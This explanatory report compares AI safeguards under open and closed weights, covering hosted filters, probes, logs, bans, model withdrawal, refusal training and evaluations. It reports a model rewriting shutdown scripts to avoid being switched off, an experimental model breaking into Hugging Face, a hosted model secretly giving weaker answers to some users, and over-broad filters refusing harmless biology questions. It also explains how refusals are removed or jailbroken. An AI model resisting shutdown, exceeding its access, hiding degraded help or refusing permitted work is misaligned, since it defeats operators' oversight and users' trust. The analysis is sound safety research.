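# Which AI alignment interventions stay useful whether frontier weights are open or closed

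## Open weights, closed weights and a test for sorting safeguards

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. To align models and, more broadly, to keep AI from doing serious harm, developers use measures such as removing dangerous material from training data, training models to decline harmful requests, filtering what models write and watching for abuse. Some of these measures work only while the developer keeps the model on its own computers. Others still work, wholly or partly, after the developer publishes the model or a thief copies it. Nobody knows how open frontier models, the most capable ones, will be in a few years, so anyone choosing what to work on now has reason to ask which measures will remain useful either way.

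### What a weight holder has

A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, software runs the model over an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next fragment well. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on a smaller set of data. They use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and for refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. To serve the model, someone loads the weights onto computers, runs users' requests through them and sends back the replies.

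The effects of training are stored in a model's weights, so every copy includes them. Filters, usage monitoring, identity checks and bans are hosted controls, which whoever serves the model runs on the server, so they are not copied with the weights.

A weight holder is anyone with a copy of the weights, whether the developer, a downloader or a thief. Weight holders can run the model without permission, inspect its internal activity and fine-tune it for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. For that reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a policy paper from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, treats access to the weights as the part of openness that matters most for governance.

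### Degrees of openness, and the step that nobody can take back

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model through an interface that the developer runs. Journalists and companies often loosely call open-weight models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of that term, also asks for an account of the training data, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied one. The missing data matters less for safety, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

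There are several arrangements between fully closed and fully open weights. At the closed end, customers send requests to the model but never have access to the weights. The developer can also limit who may send requests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected defenders of critical software. With hosted fine-tuning, customers also supply training examples. The developer runs the training and keeps the altered weights on its own machines, where it can check both the examples and the result. With a vetted download, chosen organisations receive the weights under an agreement. With a full release, the developer posts the weights on a public website.

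A single model can move along this range within days. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, warned that it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners helped evaluate it during those weeks. Z.ai then published the 320-billion-parameter model under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

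Other developers attach conditions. The licence of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, though TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the conditions do not apply to internal use. A licence binds only people who respect it or whom a court can reach. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although Meta's terms forbade it.

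The arrangements form a gradual series, but the developer's control drops sharply at the first download. In hosted fine-tuning, the developer still has the only copy of the weights. Once someone else has a copy, the developer depends on what other people choose to do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI together with Z.ai, calls release "one-directional", since a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The files can be copied perfectly, and the model runs without a connection to the developer. Release also makes flaws harder to fix, because a company that serves its own model can correct it for every user at once, while a corrected open model reaches only those who install it.

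Permanence has its attractions too. A user who has built something on downloaded weights knows that no provider can change or withdraw them.

### How far behind the open models are

How much harm an irreversible release can do depends on the model's capabilities. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers one dangerous capability, cyberattack. It matched leading open models with closed models of comparable performance and counted the months between their release dates. The open models trailed by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025.

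The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, graded by difficulty from work a data analyst might manage to work for specialists with more than ten years' experience. Only eight tasks were in the top grade. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every grade as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

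The other test required models to carry out a whole attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new. The headline range therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than open models in general.

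The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, though repeated runs only help on tasks that the model solves some of the time.

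AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably rated them a little too low. Its simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalls halfway, we can't tell from the record whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. The results cover only cyber, so they aren't evidence of a lag in biology.

The figure gives the age of the closed model that an open model has just matched. It does not show how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, and the two can differ when the frontier jumps, as it did in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

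AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together shortly before Moonshot released its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and scored how far each model got towards a working exploit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, at which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the American models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. On "The Last Ones", a multi-step attack, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leaders to step 28.5. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which until then only four publicly released closed models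 had done. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. The two institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards for the comparison. They called their results preliminary and based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, may explain Kimi K3's weak exploit scores. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of advanced hacking. This explanation is conjecture and depends on an accusation, but it would account for Kimi K3 scoring close to frontier models on general tests and far below them on exploit tests.

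GLM-5.3 appeared in August, and by 17 September CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete exploits on its own, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview five months earlier. They also found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but the security firm Irregular reached a compatible view of the model's abilities. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still short of the leading models. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3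 was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That is the upper end of the range AISI gave in the summer. The methods differ too much to tell whether the gap has widened since then, but there is no sign that it kept shrinking.

Estimates outside cyber are somewhat lower. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and about four in May 2026. Mozilla, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete, estimates 4.4 months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares release dates on a common scale of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights were released on 4 November, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. A lag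 measured this way grows by a day every day until the next open release, so Kimi's had reached 93 days by 3 December.

All these figures compare publicly available models, and developers may have had stronger unreleased ones for some time. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that tests can overstate the gap, because people who test open models often rent them from outside hosts, and a host that runs a model badly makes it look weaker than it is.

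A lag in months measures only how far a model trails the frontier, and a model well behind can still be good enough for a particular crime. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Four futures

The value of a safeguard depends on which of four situations it has to work in. In the first, the frontier is closed because developers stop publishing strong weights or open models fall years behind. Hosted controls then reach nearly everyone who could use a dangerous capability. Law, cost or commercial choice could close the frontier. Mozilla records that Washington debated a ban on open weights during 2026 and decided against it. In Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Ion Stoica, a computer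 scientist at Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions could keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere.

Open models are currently some months behind the best closed models, and hosted controls protect the newest capabilities for as long as that lag lasts. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without the safeguards. If open models catch up with the frontier, that time disappears, and any protection against a new capability must already be in the weights or in the outside world on the day of release.

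Stolen weights differ from all of these cases, although for the thief a theft is much the same as an open release. The thief gets the frontier model with no lag. The developer may not know about the theft, and may have prepared the model only for use behind its own hosted controls. Defenders and outside researchers do not get the copy that an open release would have given them. Theft can also happen in any of the other situations, including when every developer has decided to keep its weights closed.

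Different scenarios can hold for different capabilities. Raschka estimates that Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the frontier in general ability at release, but it was far behind on the hardest exploits.

### Four questions for any safeguard

Four questions sort safeguards by how well they carry over from one of these situations to another:

1. Where does the intervention act: on the training data, on the weights, at the point of serving, or on the world outside the model?
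2. Who can switch it off, and at what cost in effort, data and computing?
3. Does it work against hostile weight holders, careless ones, or only well-meaning ones?
4. Must it be in place before release?

Whether a safeguard carries over to a copy of a model depends on where it acts. Changes to the training data or the weights carry over, but controls applied by the hosting service do not. A defence in the outside world, such as patched software, works without being copied.

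A safeguard that is copied along with the weights can still be removed, so the test needs a separate question about how hard removal is. Customers of a hosted model can only use prompts to try to get past a safeguard. Someone who holds the weights can also tamper with the model, changing its weights or internal activity to remove the safeguard. Resistance to prompts is weak evidence of resistance to tampering. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it found the model potentially more robust to manipulation through prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are.

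The difficulty of removing safeguards also depends on the attacker's resources. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models need so much computing and skill to run and fine-tune that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. This is a fair point about today's largest releases: Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. But the point weakens over time because small models catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. Tse and colleagues also note that one person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result, so later users don't have to do that work themselves.

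Weight holders differ in what they want. A hostile one wants what the safeguard exists to prevent. A careless one has no bad purpose but will not spend time or money on safety. A well-meaning one wants the safeguard to work and will put some effort into it. People can move between these groups. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can erode a model's safety training, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often fail to detect this, so a conscientious hospital may end up with the same damaged model as a careless start-up. A well-meaning holder may also want a safeguard removed. Hall relates that after an experimental OpenAI model broke into the platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the company's investigators found that commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

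Which of these people a safeguard must withstand depends on the harm. Misuse is intentional harm, so a safeguard against it achieves little unless it withstands hostile weight holders. Loss of control is harm from a model that acts against its operators' intentions and that they can no longer reliably correct or shut down. Operators would usually want to keep a safeguard against this. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. If they are right, a method for keeping models correctable may be valuable even though a determined person could remove it. The argument has a gap, because an attacker who removes a model's refusals may also damage its other training, and many weight holders are careless.

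Developers cannot recall open weights once they are released, so any safeguard built into the weights has to be in place before release. Safeguards that act outside the model can come later and still help against copies already in circulation.

### A filter on a chatbot's outputs

A company that serves a chatbot might use a second, smaller program to read each draft reply and block any that would, for example, help someone make a nerve agent. This filter runs when the company serves the chatbot and does not change the chatbot's weights.

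A customer of the company can get past the filter only by finding wording that it fails to catch, which may be slow and may end in a ban. The filter is a separate program, so someone who runs a private copy of the chatbot can leave it out. Doing so takes no training or data, and no skill beyond what running the model requires. The filter therefore offers no protection against hostile weight holders. Careless ones will probably keep it if the developer has packaged it with the model, switched it on by default and made sure it needs little compute. A school that runs its own copy and wants the protection can get most of it.

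Any host can add a filter or replace a poor one at any time, including after release, so filters are among the easiest safeguards to repair. They are also among the least binding on anyone other than the host that runs them.

When the frontier is closed, the filter covers every user except those who manage to deceive it. When open models are some months behind, what it blocks in spring may be available unfiltered by autumn. Once open models reach the frontier, it protects only the users of hosts that choose to run it. If the weights are stolen, it still screens every paying customer, but the thief can use the model without it. If The Decoder's guess about Kimi K3 is right, the filter also keeps the replies it blocks from becoming training data for someone else's open model.

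## Controls on a hosted model

Suppose a nurse pastes a patient's blood test into a hosted chatbot and asks what the results mean. The company hosting the model may check the nurse's identity, filter the question, probe the model's internal activity as it answers, and filter the reply. It may also log the exchange. If the company later finds abuse in the log, it can close the account, repair the filters or withdraw the model.

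The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, reports that developers currently rely more on controls like these than on experimental methods for limiting what a model can do, because they can implement and assess the controls more reliably. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's assessments of its own products, since it has published figures for several of the steps.

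### Checking who is asking

An identity check lets a company offer one set of weights on different terms to different people. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program also gives life science professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology filters.

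A check can only sort users by what the company knows about them. Anthropic had no reliable way to establish a user's nationality in real time, which caused serious problems within days of the June release. Stricter checks would establish who users are but not what they intend, and would put off some honest users.

A company that serves the model can check users at every login and change the terms at any time. If it lets vetted users download the weights instead, it can check them only once, before the download.

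### Filters and probes

Next, a smaller AI model called a classifier scores the nurse's question for signs of a dangerous request. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples that follow a "constitution", a set of rules about what to block and what to allow. In a design that Anthropic researchers published in 2025, one classifier scored the question and another scored only the reply.

The meaning of a reply can depend on the question, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced separate classifiers for the question and the reply with a single "exchange classifier". It scores the question, then keeps scoring the reply in small batches as the model writes it, each time with the whole conversation as context. This took about 50% more computing. To reduce that, the team put a classifier that needs little computing in front of one that needs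 more. The first scores every exchange and passes about a tenth of them to the second, which decides which of those to block. Since the first never blocks anything itself, its false alarms use some computing but don't annoy users.

The newest version starts with a linear probe instead. As a model writes each token, it computes a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

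p = σ(w·a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* come from training, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model already computes its activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training the team averages the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't get a whole reply flagged. Exchanges with a high score go to a second stage that combines the probe with a separate classifier. Google DeepMind also screens traffic with probes.

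Cunningham and colleagues offered bounties for defeating each design. Attackers looked for a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if, on more than five of the eight questions, the answers it drew scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's.

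| Design | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 queries | Running cost (exchange classifier = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | about 0.67 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | about 0.19 |

These counts are small. At the oldest design's rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four high-risk jailbreaks, so finding two could be luck. The evidence for the two-classifier sequence is slightly stronger, since it had five high-risk jailbreaks and that rate predicts about eleven. The designs also guarded different models, and the team changed the questions and the bounties between rounds.

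The version with the probe had the lowest rate and used less than a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute. More than 1,700 hours of attacks on it produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that draws detailed answers to all eight questions. This is good evidence that it resists attackers like the participants, but weaker evidence that it resists more skilled ones. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-classifier sequence, though they needed automated tools and much effort.

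The 2025 design increased the computing needed to run the service by 23% and refused 0.38% of real requests. When Anthropic ran the probe version on live traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of requests. If the 23% is a fair baseline, the probe version adds roughly 1% to the computing needed.

The model sits between the two filters and is also trained to refuse harmful requests. That training is part of the weights, while the classifiers and the probe are separate. A probe is only a list of coefficients, so a developer could still publish one with a model for conscientious hosts to run.

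### The price of a wide filter

A flag rate of 0.05% is possible because the filter has a narrow target. Dangerous and useful work overlap much more in hacking and general biology. For Fable 5, Anthropic set its classifiers to block a wide "safety margin" of requests that were probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets just past the filter then reaches only this probably harmless material. Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these cyber safeguards in the month before launch.

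At launch the filters blocked almost all biology questions, so the nurse's question would have gone to a weaker Claude model. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic's early data showed these "fallbacks" in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average is a poor guide to how often they affect people who work in a blocked field. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. In a separate test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the weaker model passed 17.6% of the tasks that the safeguards diverted to it.

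Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the repair two months later. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from outside experts, retrained it and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about lab results now usually get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, because the wording of a request often doesn't show whether a project is for medicine or weapons. Makers of live vaccines, for instance, have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Better classifiers won't solve this, so Anthropic plans to serve professional biologists through identity checks.

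### Logs, bans and hidden limits

A filter scores one conversation at a time, but a log can reveal a pattern across many of them, or a jailbreak that succeeded last week. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep customers' data for 30 days. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, and that the logs are the next layer of defense because they help the company find successful attacks quickly and shut them down. The statement gives no figure for how much misuse the logs reveal, so monitoring is harder to judge than the filters are.

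Customers lose some privacy when their provider keeps logs. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* objects that the 30-day rule covered even business customers whose data Anthropic had promised not to retain. Anthropic said it would not train on the data, but it made no arrangement, such as storing the data with a third party, to hold it to that commitment later.

When the company finds abuse in its logs, it can ban the account. The banned person may be able to open another one, so a ban's effectiveness depends on how well the company checks identity at sign-up. Logs and bans work only when requests pass through the company's machines, so neither applies to someone who runs a private copy of the model.

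Customers cannot inspect what a host does to their requests. According to Fable 5's launch documentation, quoted in Stratechery, Anthropic had arranged for the model to respond less effectively to requests for help with building frontier language models, without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Open-source researchers and AI safety experts protested, and within days the company reversed course, telling Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limits visible. Fable 5 now openly passes such requests to a weaker model. The episode still gave customers a practical reason to prefer weights they can run themselves.

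### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Withdrawing a model is the bluntest hosted control, and either the developer or a government can order it. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. Citing national security, the government required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell in real time which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

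Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models on the same material. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process, but argued that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

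On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), that Anthropic had worked with the government to address the risks. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, which Lutnick confirmed, according to Bove (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

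The suspension showed that access to a hosted model can be controlled. Anthropic complied with a single letter, and the public lost access to the model for more than two weeks. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the order three days later would have come too late to cut off access.

It was less impressive as a response to the danger because, if Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who wanted to do what the Amazon researchers did could have used another model. The order was also impossible to follow narrowly. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality.

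Anthropic has since begun drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do and how easily others could discover it. The June finding would score close to zero on the first measure, according to Anthropic's evidence.

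### DeepSeek's model with and without its guardrails

Hosts of open-weight models can run these controls too. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its V4 Pro model and also hosts it with guardrails. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compared the August version with and without those guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but agreed the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI tested the model through an interface, without access to its internals. The tests covered cyberattack, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and included DeepSeek's April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

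In the most widely reported result, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of "relevant cases" without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI's summary does not define a relevant case, so 40% may not be the share of all runs. During this test the model also often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, and Concordia AI urges caution in interpreting the results. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or might treat the script as part of a puzzle. The two percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often the model would resist shutdown in ordinary use.

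The difference between the two figures is more informative, because the weights were the same in both conditions. The drop from 40% to 12% therefore came from the service, and someone who downloads the model doesn't get it.

Tests of deliberate misuse support the same conclusion. Jailbreak attacks that adapted to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The unguarded scores come from prompt attacks on an unaltered model. Someone with the weights who also fine-tuned the model could probably do more damage. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) notes that FAR.AI, an American research group, had already called the model's built-in safeguards brittle.

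About a week after the evaluation, DeepSeek published a policy that treats serving a model and releasing its weights as separate decisions. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), approval for the hosted service will no longer be enough for an open release.

### Keeping the only copy

A stolen copy of the model would have none of these controls, so they are only as effective as the security of the weights. Several developers made security commitments in late 2026.

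On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next frontier model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that pretraining will start in January at the earliest, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei may extend the delay if safety and security work has not progressed enough by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (第一财经 [Yicai], 2026) adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related projects and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. OpenAI disclosed the same day that it had paused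 training and evaluation of its strongest models in September to work on safety.

FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI jointly committed on 5 December to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. They will convert the most important systems sooner. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately discovered weaknesses in part of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies have not disclosed which encryption is weak, and they see no imminent threat to the public. Encryption can protect model weights in storage and in transit, so the change should make some kinds of theft harder.

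*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that even DeepSeek, which intends to keep publishing weights, promises in its new policy to guard against the theft of model parameters. This makes sense because the company may now decide to keep some models to itself.

These promises concern staff, time and repairs, so an outsider can't judge from them how hard the weights would be to steal. The 18,000 repairs are evidence of serious effort, but also that there were many weaknesses to fix.

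### Learning from a guarded model's replies

Customers can transfer some of a closed model's ability to other models without stealing its weights, by training them on its replies. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained an open model without safeguards on harmless replies from a frontier model with safeguards. This closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry ability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. The effect grew with the frontier model's ability and the amount of training data.

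An output filter blocks replies that are dangerous in themselves, so it doesn't block these. It still does some good, since Kaunismaa and colleagues found that training directly on harmful replies worked better. That fits The Decoder's guess that Anthropic's filters left Kimi K3 with too few examples of advanced hacking. But if the effect keeps growing with the guarded model's ability, more capability will leak from each new closed model than from the last.

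Usage monitoring is the more natural defence against distillation, since a company can look for customers who seem to be collecting training data. Fable 5 launched with safeguards against distillation. But once somebody has trained a second model this way, the first developer has no control over how people use that model.

### What the delay is worth

The best argument for hosted controls is that they cover the most capable models first. A new dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed model, where the developer can restrict it to vetted users and watch how people try to abuse it. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, and other estimates of the lag are shorter. Until open models catch up, people who want the new ability without its safeguards have to defeat the controls, steal the weights or wait. GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about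 five months after Mythos Preview could.

A developer that alone holds a model's weights can also limit its own use of the model. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) describes a trial rule under which Anthropic waits 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. The wait gives researchers time to study a model before using it to build its successor, but it would achieve little if a rival or a thief had the same weights.

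The delay doesn't stop people for whom last year's open model is good enough, and its value depends on how much others do before it ends. Some of the protection can continue after that, because a careful host can apply most of the controls used on a closed model to an open-weight one, though only for people who keep using that host. With guardrails on, DeepSeek's model was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models that Concordia AI tested.

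## Refusal training and trained values

A downloaded model comes without its host's filters and logs, but it still behaves as its developer trained it to. Some of that training teaches it to decline particular requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. Other training is meant to shape its behavior more broadly, such as by getting it to admit mistakes or accept being switched off. Criminals have a reason to remove the refusals, but hardly anyone benefits from running a model that deceives them.

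### How a model learns to refuse

After pretraining, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations in which an assistant answers ordinary questions and declines harmful ones. Many follow this with preference training, which uses pairs of replies to the same request and makes the model more likely to write the better one. Together, these stages are called post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used a published recipe with 2.15 million conversations, of which 150,000 (about 7%) concern safety, and 270,000 pairs of replies, of which 26,000 (just under 10%) do.

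Refusal training rewards a model for refusing without rewarding it for forgetting, so a model that could explain how a toxin attacks the nerves before post-training still has that knowledge in its weights afterwards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* by removing the refusals from a range of open-weight models, which then did about as well as the originals on test questions about biology, chemistry and cyberattacks.

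In 2024, Arditi and colleagues traced refusals to a single "direction", a fixed pattern in the model's activations like those that linear probes look for. The model declines when the pattern is strong and mostly answers when it is absent, while its replies to harmless questions hardly change. Qi and colleagues found in the same year that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of a reply. A reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, while one that opens as if the model had agreed tends to continue as help. A host can stop customers from writing the opening of the model's reply, but nobody can stop someone who holds the weights from doing so.

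This shallowness is probably to be expected, because training tends to make whatever change satisfies the examples. A simple switch between apologising and answering satisfies them without reworking all the chemistry knowledge stored in the model's weights.

### What removal costs

Removing refusals is cheap. Dombrowski and colleagues did it by fine-tuning on only 51 examples, and also with a method that needs no training. One server with eight high-end chips was enough for models of up to about 300 billion parameters. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost for the newer GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. That figure comes from a blog post and is best treated as rough, but a criminal group could easily afford even ten times as much.

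Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to remove them themselves. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk given in late 2025, Casper described searching the model-sharing site Hugging Face for two common labels and finding about 7,000 models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Many of those makers may have been tired of having harmless requests refused, and the count doesn't measure how many users mean harm. Still, a newcomer can now find such a model with one search. Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove with training built to resist tampering, but Casper considers progress there very limited.

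### The safety gap

Removing a refusal matters only if the model has something dangerous to offer once it stops refusing. The obvious way to find out would be to put realistic dangerous requests to it and have experts mark the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and thought that publishing one could itself be a security risk. They measured two simpler things and multiplied them:

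effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyberattack. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The researchers also scored whichever of the four options the model rated most probable, even if it would have written a refusal. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model agrees to answer. With a language model's help, the researchers wrote 283 requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattack. Another language model judged whether each reply complied.

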